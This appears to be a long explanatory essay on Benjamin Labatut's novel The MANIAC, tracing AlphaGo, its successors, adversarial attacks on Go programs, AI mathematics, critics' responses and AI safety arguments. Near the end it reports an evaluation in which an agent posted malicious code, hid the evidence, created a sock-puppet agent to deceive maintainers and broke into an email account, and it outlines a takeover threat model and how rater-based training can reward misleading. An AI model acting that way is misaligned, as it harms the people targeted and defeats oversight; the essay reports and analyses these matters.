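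Labatut adds more of his own to the portrait of Hassabis, who was a chess prodigy before he became a games designer and then a neuroscientist. The novel gives him a public humiliation at chess and an obsession with two of von Neumann's unfinished manuscripts, including the one on self-reproducing automata. Readers can check this portrait against Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026).

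The chess story is based on a real episode, though Labatut's version is darker. According to UnHerd's review of the biography, Hassabis was 11 and exhausted when he conceded a game to an adult, who then enjoyed showing him how he could have won. Hassabis says he realised that the clever people there were using their minds to win a game when they could be solving scientific problems. The review notes that he tells this story often and that it suits the image he has made for himself.

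Hassabis's obsession with von Neumann is more doubtful. The influences UnHerd picks out from Mallaby's biography are Newton, Turing and *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted child who must save humanity. Labatut may well have made up the obsession with von Neumann's manuscripts to connect his second and third parts. There was a real connection anyway, since the biography refers constantly to Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, and Hassabis admired the ambition of the bomb project when he was bringing researchers together for DeepMind.

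The real Hassabis can also sound like one of Labatut's characters. At a London event, he recalled that when he was six, his father told him to do his best. He said he took this to mean working until "just prior to near-death", and asked, "Isn't that logical?"

### "An entity that cannot be defeated"

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, more than three years after the match. He said that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Labatut then closes the book with AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

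DeepMind's later programs were much stronger. Around New Year 2017, an updated AlphaGo won all 60 of its unofficial online games against top players, as Fortune (2017) reported, and that May it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then learned chess, shogi and Go the same way. It still lost some games, winning only 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero and losing six of a thousand chess games against the program Stockfish.

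People can beat such programs too, using a trick that another program found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program based on AlphaGo Zero's methods. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although an ordinary amateur can beat the attacking program. In its most effective trick, it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

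In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences against this weakness: training on handmade examples of the trap, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, usually with another version of the ring. When he retired, Lee had similarly put his win in game four down to a bug, and said that a strong Chinese program still had bugs of the same kind.

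In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, apparently without any such trick. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result encouraging, but the conditions favored Shin. He started with two stones on the board, worth about 17 or 18 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, mostly by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean Go player Shin Jinseo defeats KataGo* (2026) and Guancha's *With a two-stone handicap, the world's top-ranked Korean player beats AI* (2026).

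It was still a considerable achievement, because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals who had the same two stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap was necessary because people can no longer play the best programs on even terms. Lee was therefore right about ordinary play, but within three years his sentence was wrong as a claim about what is possible on a Go board.

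### Go after AlphaGo

Professional players began to learn from the programs, and their play seemed to improve. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), studied more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to measure how each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had been fairly steady for decades and rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. One weakness of the method is that a player who copies a program's moves will naturally score well when those moves are evaluated with another program.

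Copying AI moves has become a large part of a professional Go player's job. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a report from Seoul in MIT Technology Review, describes professionals trying to match the computer's recommendations as closely as they can, which has made their openings more alike. This needn't contradict Shin's study, since a move can be new to human Go and still become what everybody plays a year later. A commenter on the essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* writes that the engines are so strong that they make poor partners for reviewing a game, and that conversation between players suffers.

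Lee's view has changed with the occasion. The Decoder quotes him telling The New York Times in 2024 that losing had meant his "entire world was collapsing", and warning that for others too it "may not be a happy ending". The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he told Google Korea the same year that playing AlphaGo was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, and that learning Go from AI was like looking at the answer sheet.

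By the match's tenth anniversary, Lee Sedol was a professor at a technical university in Ulsan and more cheerful. On 9 March 2026 he returned to the hotel where he had lost, for a product launch by the Korean company Enhans. Hassabis's anniversary essay, published the next day, quotes him calling the match "a definitive preview of the AI era". *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026) reports that in July Lee told business leaders that conviction, philosophy and narrative belong only to humans. He also said that AI had widened the gap between Go players, because the best players make the best use of it. Some of these remarks come from events held by companies that sell AI, where a gloomy speech would have been awkward. Still, the novel's ending is sadder than Lee's later life has been.

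Hassabis now treats move 37 as a beginning. When he met Lee again in Seoul in April 2026, he called the move the match's "most incredible moment", according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). But in the March essay, he wrote that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, which is much more than finding a new move in it.

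### Another Deep Blue?

Critics disagree about this part more than any other. Becca Rothfeld, in The Washington Post, called it the book's "most extraordinary segment", and Ed Simon found it riveting. Garrett Biggs, in the Chicago Review of Books, found it disappointing after the first two parts and wrote that the novel "starts to sound like a stale thinkpiece" when Labatut writes of a future that inspires hope and horror. The New York Review of Books said that at times the chapter could have come from ChatGPT.

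The last two have a point about the prose. Labatut writes best from inside someone's head, and here he mostly reports. The match is still gripping, and a plain account suits it better than another feverish one would have. But the plain style also makes the general statements about AI easier to challenge, because they no longer come from a half-mad character.

Biggs also objected, in October 2023, that it was too early to tell whether AlphaGo was the first glimmer of true artificial intelligence, as Labatut suggests, or would one day look like "a souped-up cousin" of Deep Blue. His doubt was reasonable then but is much less convincing now.

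Deep Blue's makers built it for chess and wrote much of its position evaluation by hand, so little of it could be reused for other problems. AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions through training, which let DeepMind build successors that trained without human games, played games with other rules, and, with MuZero in 2020, learned without being given the rules. DeepMind then applied the method to mathematics with AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls AlphaGo's most direct descendant. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove formal statements. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

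Two years later, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, proved that this can happen without any outside force. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

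AlphaGo doesn't deserve all the credit for this. OpenAI's agents are not adapted Go programs, and Dean doubts that even some of DeepMind's own successes, such as the protein program AlphaFold, owe their central ideas to AlphaGo. But the newer systems learn in broadly the same way. They begin with what people have written or played, then practise on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as winning a game of Go or writing a valid formal proof. Labatut chose the right match to end on, though he couldn't have known how soon AI would have similar success in mathematics.

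Mathematicians have since had to ask what Go players asked in 2016. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Their objection is close to Lee's remark about the answer sheet, and closer still to Ehrenfest's despair at a physics that gave correct answers nobody could picture.

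## What have readers in AI, critics and Labatut himself made of its warning?

Nine months after the novel came out, Labatut wrote about AI in his own voice, rather than through characters, in *The Gods of Logic* (2024), an essay in Harper's Magazine. The essay is therefore the best guide to what he thinks, and in it he is less certain of doom than many of his readers.

### "The Gods of Logic"

Labatut opens with the Butlerian Jihad, a war in the distant past of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Machines had almost enslaved humanity, and people spent nearly a hundred years destroying every machine that could think. The war left behind a ban on AI and a religious commandment against making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". Labatut is most interested in the idea that the rebels were also fighting a machinelike attitude in themselves. He quotes Herbert's line that people once handed their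 thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them.

He then traces AI's origins, beginning with George Boole, a cobbler's son who believed that God meant him to discover the rules of human thought. In the mid-nineteenth century Boole invented an algebra with only two values, true and false. He applied it to the problem of evil and concluded, from four premises about God and pain, that absolute evil doesn't exist and that pain is an instrument of good. The story is typical of Labatut in that flawless reasoning from doubtful premises leads to a chilling conclusion.

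In the 1930s Claude Shannon, a graduate student at MIT, noticed that an electrical switch is either on or off, just as a statement in Boole's algebra is either true or false. Engineers could therefore use the algebra to design circuits. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts applied it to the brain. Their artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total reaches a threshold. In the notation later researchers use, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ fires when

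w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ,

where each w is the strength of a connection and θ is the threshold. With two inputs of strength 1, a threshold of 2 makes the neuron compute "and", and a threshold of 1 makes it compute "or". A connection that suppresses firing gives "not", and a network of such neurons can carry out any operation in Boole's logic. Pitts later burned his work on a further model and died alone in a boarding house.

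The last member of the line is Geoffrey Hinton, who really is Boole's great-great-grandson. In the 1980s most researchers thought a machine would have to reason as Boole imagined people did, by handling symbols according to rules. Hinton thought a network could learn by adjusting the strengths of its connections, the w's in the formula. He pointed out that crows solve puzzles without language. He turned out to be right. In spring 2023 he left Google to warn people about the result. Labatut quotes him saying that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

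Hinton's descent from Boole is an appealing connection, but it undermines Labatut's title, because Hinton succeeded by giving up Boole's theory of thought. Neural networks do run on Boolean circuits, but so do vacuum cleaners, as Labatut himself mentions. Nobody writes out the logical rules that a trained network follows, and most of its abilities and faults come from its training. Labatut reports Hinton's disagreement with Boole but still calls AI the God of Logic. The association of AI with logic is hard to give up. When the blogger Jason Kottke linked to the essay, a reader commented that AI is modelled almost exclusively on "left brain thinking".

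Labatut thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, is less likely than ordinary damage to society and the economy, and may be impossible. He mentions the suspicion that companies spread the horror story to attract investors. But he says the fear is hard to dispel because it dates back to when people huddled in caves while animals sniffed around outside. That may explain why the fear persists, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

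His advice is more practical. He writes that people still have to decide what limits to set, and that they should keep AI from concentrating power among the few people able to make it. He also recommends fiction as a way of looking ahead, since no expert can foresee what is coming. In *Dune*, humanity survives by becoming so varied and free that statistics can't predict it. Fiction can help people imagine a situation they have never met, but it can't help them work out how likely that situation is, and by 2026 much of the argument about AI was about likelihood.

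### Readers who work with AI

People who build AI have said little about *The MANIAC*. Neither Hassabis, who is a character in it, nor Hinton seems to have discussed it in public. No researcher at a leading laboratory appears to have responded to it at length.

The fullest response from inside an AI company is Johnson's (2026) *Review of The MANIAC, by Benjamin Labatut*. Johnson, a technical writer who works on Google Maps, takes the book's main idea to be that logic pushed to its limits ends in madness. He was most struck by the scene in which Klára asks von Neumann to help with a broken garage door. Von Neumann is studying the printouts of Barricelli's digital universe and ignores her. She waits until he goes to the toilet, locks herself in his study and sets fire to the printouts, and the scene ends in a breakdown and a miscarriage. Johnson thinks the rest of us are like Klára, waiting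 for clever people to come out and fix the door.

Johnson connected most with the Go match, which he calls "the death of play". A member of his book club compared Lee's position to a tug of war against a brick wall. Johnson recognises something of this in his own life, a worry that is smaller than extinction and doesn't depend on any forecast. At work, AI writes documentation faster and more accurately than people do, and he is glad to be rid of the drudgery. But he writes less on his blog now, and can hardly stand typing out an essay word by word.

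Hedgecock, in *Jousting with armageddon*, a review for the Morning Star, recognised the book's builders from his own experience. Some forty years earlier, he wrote neural network simulations of social and biological systems. He and his co-workers had misgivings because they tended to ignore whatever they couldn't code, but solving the problems intoxicated them. Labatut makes the same charge against von Neumann on a larger scale.

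Writers on technology and science policy have mostly enjoyed the book without arguing about its warning. The economist Alex Tabarrok, on the blog Marginal Revolution, picks out two themes: fear and awe of great intelligence, and the closeness of rationality to insanity. He asks what the second means for AI but doesn't answer, moving on to the defeats of Kasparov, Lee and Ke Jie, and concludes that the book is a good read. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen had already said that many of the stories would be familiar to their readers. On a forum popular with AI safety researchers, an amateur reviewer called the book a favourite of the decade but advised people to skip the last part and watch the AlphaGo documentary instead.

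Mathieu Denis, who heads a centre at the International Science Council, was more enthusiastic. In *"The Maniac" by Benjamin Labatut*, he writes that readers finish the book feeling they understand AI's pioneers better, which he thinks is useful for shaping the technology's future. But he also repeats as fact that von Neumann stopped working on theoretical mathematics after Gödel, though von Neumann did some of his best pure mathematics later. The novel's account of how the builders went wrong is partly invented, which matters if people are going to use it as a guide to AI policy.

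Josh Trapani's more interesting idea, in Issues in Science and Technology, is that Labatut's von Neumann resembles an AI. Von Neumann's old tutor Szegő describes "a sinister, machinelike intelligence" without the restraints that other people have, and von Kármán speaks of a childlike moral blindness. Von Neumann never tells his own story, as if his brain were as impenetrable as a computer. On this reading, the novel contains an artificial mind long before AlphaGo appears, and the most alarming thing about that mind is that it has great ability and no particular concern for anyone.

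### Von Neumann as a patron saint

Two weeks after the novel's American publication, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a very different view of von Neumann. Andreessen (2023) ends *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" whose work, he claims, will turn the reader into an optimist. The list includes von Neumann, Richard Feynman and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Von Neumann's name appears nowhere else in the manifesto, so Andreessen gives no reason for including him.

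The manifesto is as mythological as anything in Labatut. Andreessen calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and wants people to become technological supermen. He believes any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that these preventable deaths are a form of murder. He says a campaign to demoralise society has run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", and insists that people will always be the masters of technology.

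The real von Neumann is an awkward fit as a patron saint of Andreessen's techno-optimism. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Trapani discusses, he wrote that "for progress there is no cure". Andreessen could happily have quoted that line, but von Neumann was describing a predicament. He thought useful and dangerous technologies were extremely hard to separate, and he had no complete recipe for surviving them, only the qualities people would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Labatut also leaves out much of this modesty, and his von Neumann is more exciting than the real one but less useful to anyone trying to decide what to do.

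### The reviews

The book did well with critics. According to Penguin Random House, The Washington Post and Publishers Weekly put it in their top tens of 2023, Barack Obama named it one of his favourite books of the year, and it was nominated for the Carnegie Medal. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics who works in a field von Neumann helped to found, called it one of the best books he read that year.

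Most favourable reviews took the warning seriously, at least as a mood. Kirkus Reviews (2023) described the prevailing feeling as dread that humanity is engineering its own undoing. Nautilus' *The Creeping Techno-Horror of "The MANIAC"* (2023) interpreted the book as showing the history of the bomb repeating itself with AI. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* (2023) opened with the Butlerian Jihad eight months before Labatut did, and argued that the real question is how to preserve our humanity, rather than whether machines will destroy us.

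Western Sydney University's *Nuclear bombs, AI and the madness of reason* compares the novel with the sociologist Max Weber's fear that science would leave a world of cold, practical calculation without mystery. The reviewer thinks Labatut shows how wrong Weber was, since the science behind the bomb and AI is wildly abstract and speculative. That describes Labatut's scientists well, as they are much more like mystics than accountants, but it only partly fits today's AI industry, where much of the work is commercial and mundane.

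The hostile readers have different complaints. The critic in the New York Review of Books objects to the old Faustian pattern in which every gift brings a loss and genius must lead to misery, and suspects some anti-intellectual pleasure in it, since it consoles "all of us 'normals'". The blogger jmduke expected to love the book but found the voices thin and alike, and didn't have much fun reading it.

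Book and Film Globe's reviewer rejects the warning, calling AI an unprofitable "solution in search of a problem." The reviewer finds it more frightening that von Neumann might have been wrong and that the future might hold no gods, mechanical or otherwise. This is a good joke about a solemn book, but its dismissal of AI has aged badly now that AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations.

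### Does it take a mad genius?

In Labatut's novel, the danger comes from the people who build the machines and from logic itself. Many AI safety researchers think it comes from something much more mundane, the way developers train AI systems. One of them, Paul Christiano, explained this in November 2026 at a lecture series in Toronto organised by Hinton. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

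Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions that matter, and that anybody who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Labatut had called superintelligence perhaps impossible little more than two years earlier.

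Christiano's explanation starts from the method he helped to create. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The developers want the model to help people, but they reward high scores. Usually the same answer achieves both. But a model can sometimes score higher by misleading the rater, and training then encourages it to mislead. A more capable model finds more ways to do this, and people find them harder to spot.

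*Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. While working on a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the software's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. Nobody had asked for any of this, and the agent only had to be good at completing challenges to do it, not mad or hateful.

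AlphaGo is a useful comparison because it was built to win at Go, and winning was exactly what its makers wanted. Its willingness to accept a narrow win still puzzled people, who expected a strong player to try for a bigger one. That misunderstanding was harmless in Go. Labatut uses AlphaGo's cautious moves to make the program seem alien, but they are also the simplest illustration in his book of what safety researchers worry about.

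The two accounts agree that intelligence doesn't bring goodness with it. Hinton told the Toronto audience that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things, and Szegő could have said the same of his pupil. They disagree about whether logic is to blame. When an agent cheats to finish a task, the fault is in the goal it was given rather than in too much reason. Labatut fears that a few people will have too much power, whereas Christiano fears that those people will lose control as well. Careful, likeable developers could cause the disaster Christiano fears as easily as maniacs could. Hinton said that he and his colleagues had assumed for years that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing.

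A defender of the novel can answer that Christiano explains how the systems might go wrong, but not why people carry on building them. Christiano's own estimates depend heavily on what the builders do. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year looks more like 10% than 1%, and is significantly higher if the builders go at full speed without serious precautions. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Labatut writes best about ambition, rivalry and the pleasure of a hard problem, which all strongly affect whether such a pause will happen.

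This defence works well for Labatut's portrait of the builders, though not for his case against logic. The plan Christiano described to Patel also supports the defence, because reviewers would have accused Labatut of exaggerating if he had given that plan to von Neumann. Christiano said that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders should help for the next few generations, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that the AIs will work out the rest themselves as they rapidly become more powerful.
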